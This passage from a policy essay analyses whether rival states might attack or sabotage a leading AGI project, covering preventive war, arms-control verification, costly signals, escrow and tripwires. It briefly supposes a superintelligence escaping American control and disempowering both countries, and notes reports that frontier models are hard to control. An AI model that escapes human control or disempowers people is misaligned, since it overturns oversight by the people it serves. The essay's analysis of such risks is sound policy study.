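This restraint could fail quickly if an intelligence explosion became obvious. Rendall and colleagues cite the risks that the United States took over Soviet missiles in Cuba as a sign that a state might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival's decisive advantage. But the United States had many more nuclear weapons and controlled the surrounding sea, while a lagging AI power would be taking a similar risk from a weaker position.

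If disbelief prevents attacks, explaining what AI might do could make attacks more likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes this as a trap for people who advise governments (Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*). He expects most people to answer that keeping policymakers in the dark is crazy, but he doesn't think this settles the matter. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty about AGI could strengthen the pressure to act, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure.

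The evidence on whether China is pursuing AGI is mixed. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, considers four answers in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He concludes that the truth is a messy combination of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing, but it isn't the guiding goal for Chinese AI developers that it is for those in Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

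Rendall and colleagues likewise find that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people and organisations associated with the United States created almost all of the story that China is in such a race. But public behaviour is limited evidence, because a government with a secret project would also avoid talking about it.

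Delaney expects China to become much more aware of the stakes over the coming years, as AI improves and its effects become more visible. But he thinks the Chinese establishment may still struggle to take speculation about a decisive advantage seriously.

Chinese leaders might fear an American superintelligence even if they didn't expect the United States to dominate them. Delaney points out that a superintelligence that escaped American control could disempower both countries. Under MAIM, fear of domination or of loss of control could be a reason for sabotage. A government worried about loss of control also has a reason to want an agreement that slows both countries down. Delaney thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI in return for American ones.

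### What can a laggard do short of war?

The laggard's most obvious response is to work faster, and it can start without proof of what the leader is doing. It could spend more on chips and researchers, or cut back on safety work. Rendall and colleagues stress that building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely. China is short of advanced chips, so skipping safety work may be one of the few ways it could speed up immediately. The leader could then see a rival gaining on it and do the same.

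A laggard could instead copy or steal the leader's work, in which case the leader may never get far enough ahead to be worth attacking. Delaney's main doubt is that the laggard may have too little computing power to keep up. Suppose the laggard steals the leader's best model but has only a tenth as many chips. The leader can use ten times as many copies of that model to do AI research, so the gap starts to widen again right after the theft.

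The chance of stealing a model can still determine whether an attack makes sense. In the earlier example, the laggard struck only if it thought the chance of a bad outcome was above about 44%. Suppose it puts that chance at 60%, but thinks it has a 40% chance of stealing the finished model in time and escaping the danger. The chance of a bad outcome then falls to 36%, so the laggard does better to wait. If the leader improves its security and cuts the chance of theft to 20%, the chance of a bad outcome rises to 48%, and a strike may look worthwhile again.

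Some forms of pressure don't involve AI, such as the sanctions, export controls and proxy wars that Delaney mentions. In October 2025, for example, China announced broad controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for chipmaking equipment and many weapons, and then suspended most of the controls under a trade truce with the United States. Sanctions and export controls can hurt the leader without killing anyone, and a government can withdraw them if it gets what it wants. But they also hurt the country that imposes them, and may do little to slow an AI project that has already stockpiled what it needs.

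A lagging power with a promising idea might start its own secret project, as the Soviet Union did during the Second World War. China's shortage of chips gives its researchers a reason to look for methods that need less computing power. Delaney thinks Chinese scepticism about large language models could also lead researchers to work on different designs. Most such projects would probably fail, but one that succeeded with few chips would be much harder for the United States to detect than a giant data centre.

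Sabotage is more dangerous than any of these, though a laggard might be able to deny responsibility. Stokes writes that a laggard could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would stop a rival's AI programme.

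A secret attack also can't serve as a warning. If the leader blames a software fault for its failed training run, it will fix the fault and continue. The laggard gains time, but can't use the attack to demand a slowdown without admitting to it. Covert attacks could also cause trouble in a later crisis. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that a rival had already broken into its systems, and both sides might then expect to win.

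Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that better AI-driven surveillance and projects that resist cyberattacks could make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. The threat behind MAIM would then depend on missile strikes, which they think would be dangerously unstable. The UK AI Security Institute's recent tests suggest that attackers are also improving quickly, though nobody was defending the simulated network. If defences eventually outpaced attacks, a lagging power might feel pressure to use cyberattacks while they still worked.

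### Data centres as military targets

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks are evidence that private ownership does not put data centres off limits in wartime. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* predicts that adversaries seeking to harm their rivals will take more interest in data centres.

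Iran's attacks are weak evidence that a laggard would start a war over AI, because Iran was already at war and hit sites in two countries that have no nuclear weapons. Nothing suggests it was trying to stop anyone from building AGI. A Chinese strike on data centres in Indiana or Texas would be an attack on a nuclear power. Delaney notes that physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms, whereas cyberattacks are already common.

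American data centres may be easier to attack than their importance suggests. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the industry is not officially designated as critical infrastructure, so no federal agency is responsible for analysing new threats to it and coordinating with the companies. Poor protection makes every form of sabotage more useful to a lagging power, which strengthens the case for attacking rather than waiting.

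If someone bombs a leading AI project, it may well be during a war that started over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to become a war. Delaney adds that once fighting over Taiwan had begun, attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish. Similarly, the Allies attacked the heavy water plant in Norway when they were already fighting Germany and had little to lose by escalating.

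### The leader may be the likelier attacker

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) use three scenarios to study how pressure for preventive action could lead to war. They conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, but that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

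According to Clark's summary, the framework has four variables: the expected shift in power, how well preventive action would work, its downsides, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The fourth variable also covers the expectation that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without going to war. The risk of preventive action is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will keep those advantages for a long time.

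These variables suggest why a monopolist might be more willing to attack than a laggard. Before anyone has AGI, a laggard would have to attack on the basis of a forecast. A state that already has AGI knows much more about what AGI can do, and therefore what it would lose if a rival caught up. It might also be able to use its AGI to make an attack more effective or to limit the damage from retaliation. However, a monopolist pulling ahead rapidly might see no need to attack, and a laggard's nuclear weapons would still restrain the monopolist if Fearon is right about retaliation.

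The finding fits the nuclear record, where most attackers were stronger states trying to stop weaker ones from catching up. It weakens the case that the laggard would strike first, but it doesn't make the laggard safer. A laggard that expects to be attacked when it begins to catch up has one more reason to act before the leader finishes, and a strong reason to hide its progress.

Stokes's report is about this kind of fear in Washington. He recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. The United States currently leads by some months, but Stokes thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough, perhaps helped by its strength in robotics. The United States would then be behind, with little time to respond.

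Among other measures, he wants Washington to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres, possibly before China has AGI. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French trade-press article, quotes his warning that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He has also said American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such an attack.

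The hardest part of acting early may be knowing when to act. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) acknowledges that AGI's arrival may be neither a distinct event nor visible to outsiders. It also argues that AGI wouldn't automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. If so, the United States would have some time to respond after a Chinese breakthrough, and an early strike would risk a nuclear war to prevent an advantage that might never appear.

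William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called it reckless to bomb data centres over how China might use them in the future. A commentary on 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site based in Canada, took up his criticism in September 2026. It accepted that a think tank's report isn't government policy, but said that discussing such strikes openly would poison relations between China and the United States. Chinese officials who took the proposal seriously would have good reason to keep an advanced project secret until the United States could no longer stop it.

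## Can openness, reassurance or protection remove the fear?

Letting the rival closely watch the leader's AI work could remove the rival's fear that the leader will finish in secret, but not its fear of what the leader would do afterwards. To remove that second fear, the leader would have to make a believable promise not to abuse its lead, or the rival would need a way to survive the abuse. All these remedies have drawbacks, and some undermine others.

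### Why states rarely let inspectors in

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom give inspectors enough access to their territory to show that they aren't secretly building weapons. Two rivals could both save money by agreeing to limit their weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the other would cheat in secret, but a state could end that fear by giving inspectors this access.

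Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections can reveal too much. Someone who checks a military base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the other side would do better to attack. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

In their model, a state can try to build a banned weapon in secret. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. Success would leave the state better off by *G* than having no deal at all, and the most the other side could offer it for keeping the deal is *S*, measured in the same way. If an attempt hasn't succeeded yet, the other side detects it with probability τ. A deal that relies on spying alone can work only if

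δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

where δ is again the discount factor. To use made-up numbers, let δ be 0.95, λ be 0.1, *k* be 0.1 and *S* be 2. If *G* is 10, spies must have at least a 39% chance of detecting an attempt. If *G* is 15, they need 66%. When spies can't manage this, the deal needs inspectors, who may discover things that make an attack easier. This is discouraging for AI, because a bigger prize for cheating requires deeper inspections, and the feared prize is enormous.

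Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three arms races that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to confirm that Germany remained weaker. The most successful interwar limits covered only the construction of large warships, which spies could check. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help.

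Counting data centres and chips is the AI equivalent of counting warships. But a laggard mostly wants to know how good the leader's internal models are and what they are for, and finding that out would require much more access. That access could also show the laggard which methods to copy and which sites to attack.

### Could inspectors check an AI project cheaply?

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine how a technology's mix of civilian and military uses affects the chances of arms control. They think AI is an especially hard case. In their chapter of the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place it in a "dead zone", where military and civilian versions look almost the same and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can check a nuclear power plant without learning much about the country's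 tanks and aircraft, but to check a general-purpose AI model they would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how people were using it, which could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses.

Vaynman and Volpe therefore propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI easier to recognise. Its members could put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips, or develop them on separate networks. The superpowers have deliberately created such a difference before. In the 1960s they deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and still launched space rockets from above ground, so outsiders could easily tell them apart.

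A footnote restricts the proposal, however, to cases where any secret advantage from cheating is short-lived and limited, and where being first to AGI would not allow a state to eliminate its rivals. The cartel could therefore work only if the fear of a decisive capability were largely mistaken. It would also do little about a general-purpose internal model, which would carry no military watermark until someone put it in a weapon.

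Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, is more hopeful about verification. In his chapter of the same collection, he suggests that states account for how they use most of their computing power, to reduce the unexplained part, which he calls "dark compute". Special hardware might also confirm particular facts about a model without revealing the model itself. This would greatly ease the trade-off, because inspectors would learn little beyond what they came to check. But even a small amount of dark compute could hide an important discovery, since it could easily include the 14 million tokens that Anthropic's model used to find its 3-SAT algorithm.

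Political change may also allow a deal that seems impossible today. Jane Vaynman argues in her 2026 book, *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to a New Books Network summary. That gives governments a reason to develop verification methods before they have a partner willing to use them.

### Is it safer to go fast?

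The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in the long period before AGI, when states can't tell how far along their rivals are. In her chapter, she argues that faster progress would shorten this period if rivals could see that progress. She also thinks AGI could help governments understand each other. For example, a government considering a blockade could use AGI to forecast how the other side would interpret it. States and companies would build their own forecasting systems but agree on common ways to test them.

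Brundage thinks the speed itself is dangerous. Companies in a close race skip safety work, and he notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies under which they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to set up crisis communications. AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and a state that thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might strike on incomplete information.

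Kreps and Brundage agree more about openness than about speed. Kreps wants governments to be able to follow each other's progress through published test results and the computing power that projects use. She recognises that each state would be tempted to keep its own secrets while its rival opened up. If progress sped up without more openness, the laggard would have more to fear. In the simple model of the laggard's choice, if the chance of completion doubled from 6% to 12% a period, the chance of a warning would have to rise from 40% to 70% to keep the risk of completion without warning the same.

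Kreps also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, fits his forecast much better. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short even if nobody hurries, which weakens Kreps's case for speed but not her case for openness.

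### Promising not to abuse a lead

Even a perfectly visible project could frighten a laggard that didn't trust the leader. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could commit itself to "restraint", meaning that it wouldn't threaten another country's survival even if AI made that easy. Besides the power shift problem described earlier, they identify a *type shift* problem, which is that the leader's intentions may change. A new president might have different aims from the old one, or leaders with no interest in dominating other countries might become interested once it was easy.

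A state can try to show good intentions through a *costly signal*, an action that a state with bad intentions would lose too much by taking. Patell and Guest's model shows why this is difficult. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. Suppose dominating the laggard is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing extra to a restrained one, and each side would lose 10 in a preventive war.

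If the leader gives up 5 as a gesture of goodwill, the laggard learns nothing. A restrained leader would give up 5 to avoid a war, and an aggressive one would do so even more readily because it expects to gain 100 later. A promise doesn't help if the leader would lose only 20 by breaking it, since an aggressive leader would break it and still come out 80 ahead. The promise is believable only if the leader would lose at least 100 by breaking it. Both kinds of leader would then make the promise and keep it, so the laggard still couldn't tell them apart but wouldn't need to.

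A leading country that broke a promise to a rival probably wouldn't suffer much from the damage to its reputation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking such a promise if they benefited from it, and other countries might no longer have the power to punish the United States. Patell and Guest therefore consider *escrow*, in which the leading country gives something valuable to a third party that can withhold it if the country breaks its word. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. To prevent that, the United States would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time. But a leading country with enough chips at home might accept the loss, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would agree to such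 an arrangement today.

*Foreclosure guarantees* go further by making abuse difficult or impossible. A developer might train its AI to refuse any request to help conquer another country. A weapon might switch itself off if it crossed a certain border, which is easier to arrange than a weapon that can judge who started a war. The hard part is making sure the guarantee holds:

- Developers can't yet make AI models refuse requests reliably, and employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have said that their companies' strongest internal models are hard to control at all.
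- A model that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that someone else turned into weapons.
- It might also help to build a successor without the same limits.
- The laggard would need to know that the leader had no other powerful models hidden somewhere, which would require the intrusive inspections that states usually refuse.

Another idea is an automatic penalty for breaking the promise. Patell and Guest cite as a precedent the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the renewed sanctions. Even an automatic penalty needs states willing and able to enforce it, and there might be none if the leader is dominant.

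Companies could already write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and Congress could demand more control over secret weapons programmes and first strikes. The wording of any new law would matter, because an AI-run attack might involve no soldiers and end within hours. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. New rules about AI weapons could also alarm a rival by suggesting that the United States was about to have them.

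Patell and Guest accept that none of this would fully reassure a laggard that was certain of the worst. But they argue that a real laggard would probably be less certain, so partial reassurance could be enough. In the earlier example, the laggard attacked only if it put the chance of a bad outcome above about 44%. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that the capability will be decisive and an 80% chance that the leader would then abuse it. The combined chance is 48%, so the laggard may attack. If modest measures reduce the 80% to 70%, the combined chance falls to 42%, and it waits.

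This works only for a laggard already close to the threshold. If the laggard were 90% sure that the capability would be decisive, the leader would have to bring the chance of abuse below about 49%. However, the leader may need to keep a promise only until the laggard catches up.

### Protecting the project, and surviving the result

Karl Mueller's chapter sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into three approaches. A state can *protect and preempt* by making an attack less likely to succeed. It can *threaten and respond* by making the consequences of an attack worse for the attacker. Or it can *reassure and reward* by making leaving the project alone more attractive to the rival.

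Protection includes stronger defences, spare equipment and hidden sites. It is expensive, and the attacker can look for whatever the defender has left exposed. Protection can also mean destroying a rival's weapons before the rival uses them, which might start the war the defender wanted to avoid.

Threats of punishment should help deter a large missile attack, but they do much less to deter sabotage that nobody can trace. The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a laggard, because it might be glad to lose its own weaker AI programme in exchange for stopping the leader's.

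Rewards could include joint AI development or technology exchanges. Mueller thinks rewards work best when the benefits continue over time and stop if the other side misbehaves. But shared technology can make a rival better at attacking.

These approaches can conflict. One form of reassurance is to leave AI infrastructure deliberately open to attack, an idea for which Mueller cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state can't do this and also protect the same infrastructure as well as possible. Mueller prefers measures that threaten nobody, such as adding spare capacity and getting better at tracing attacks. He also advises a leading state not to exaggerate AGI's military power when its rival is already nervous. This would require few resources, but the American government has little control over what AI companies tell their investors.

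*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens on the way to AGI. In nuclear strategy, a country "rides out" an attack if it can absorb the blow and still respond. Under the proposed strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it.

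The same idea might do more for peace if the laggard adopted it. In the simple model, the laggard has no reason to attack if it expects to do at least as well by living with the leader's finished capability as by striking. China could move towards this by making its nuclear forces harder to find and its military networks harder to disable. These changes take time, however, and the leader's preparations could make them seem more urgent. A defence against a rival's AI weapons might also weaken the rival's ability to retaliate, so the rival could mistake it for preparation to attack.

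*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by RAND's Michael Mazarr, proposes Resilient Equilibrium, a related alternative to threats of sabotage. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI infrastructure harder to disrupt. Mazarr argues that the sabotage doctrine gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first.

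Mazarr admits the two countries don't trust each other enough for promises alone to work. His plan also relies on superintelligence arriving in many small, uneven steps, so that neither side faces sudden defeat. He accepts that leaders might behave differently if a single clear threshold appeared. When both countries invest heavily to avoid falling behind, each may think the other is trying to get ahead.

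Mueller and Mazarr both include hiding AI sites among the ways to protect them. Hiding a site makes an attack less useful, but it also makes it more likely that the project will finish unseen, and the net effect depends on how well the hiding works. In the earlier case, the chance of completion is 6% a period and the laggard has a 40% chance of a warning, so it waits. If hiding lowers the chance of a warning to 10% but reduces the value of a strike only from 0.3 to 0.28, the laggard attacks. If hiding cuts the value of a strike to 0.2, the laggard waits, even with no chance of a warning. Partly hidden projects may therefore be the most dangerous, since they look suspicious but are still worth attacking.

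A leader might avoid some of this conflict by hiding locations but not quantities. During the Cold War, each side could use satellites to count the other's missile submarines under construction, even though the submarines were hard to find at sea. An AI leader could declare its total computing power and keep secret only where it stored backup copies of its models. The laggard would then know that bombing the main sites wouldn't destroy the leader's best models. It would also have less reason to suspect a huge hidden project, though it still wouldn't know how good the models were.

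### Is there a tripwire for AI?

Altman often favours a small tripwire force to deter land grabs, and he considers the lack of Japanese troops on the Senkakus a serious weakness. Sending some would be risky, but Japan's chance to do so is shrinking as China grows stronger. A local ally's troops may not be enough to deter an attack, but stationing American troops may not be worth the risks and costs.

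The laggard can't use a garrison to block an AI project, because the leader can finish a model inside its own borders without attacking anyone. The closest substitute would be a safeguard that the leader had to break openly before it could finish in secret. Foreign inspectors stationed permanently at the largest data centres might do this, since the leader would have to expel or deceive them to hide the last stage. Another possibility is chips that would run very large training jobs only with both governments' approval. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that hardware capable of enforcing limits on AI could still take several years to develop.

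These substitutes would be weaker than soldiers. The Western garrisons in Berlin mattered because an attack on them could have brought the United States into a war. Expelling an inspector would only warn the laggard, which would still have to decide whether to act. The warning could also be false, because the leader might expel inspectors after catching one stealing secrets. The leader could also avoid the tripwire by making its breakthrough at a small site that nobody was inspecting.

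Ordinary tripwires could still be useful after the leader had finished, if its new capability was less than decisive. A leader that wanted a rival's island would have to attack the soldiers on it and worry about how the rival would respond. A decisive capability would remove that worry, so the soldiers would no longer deter the leader.
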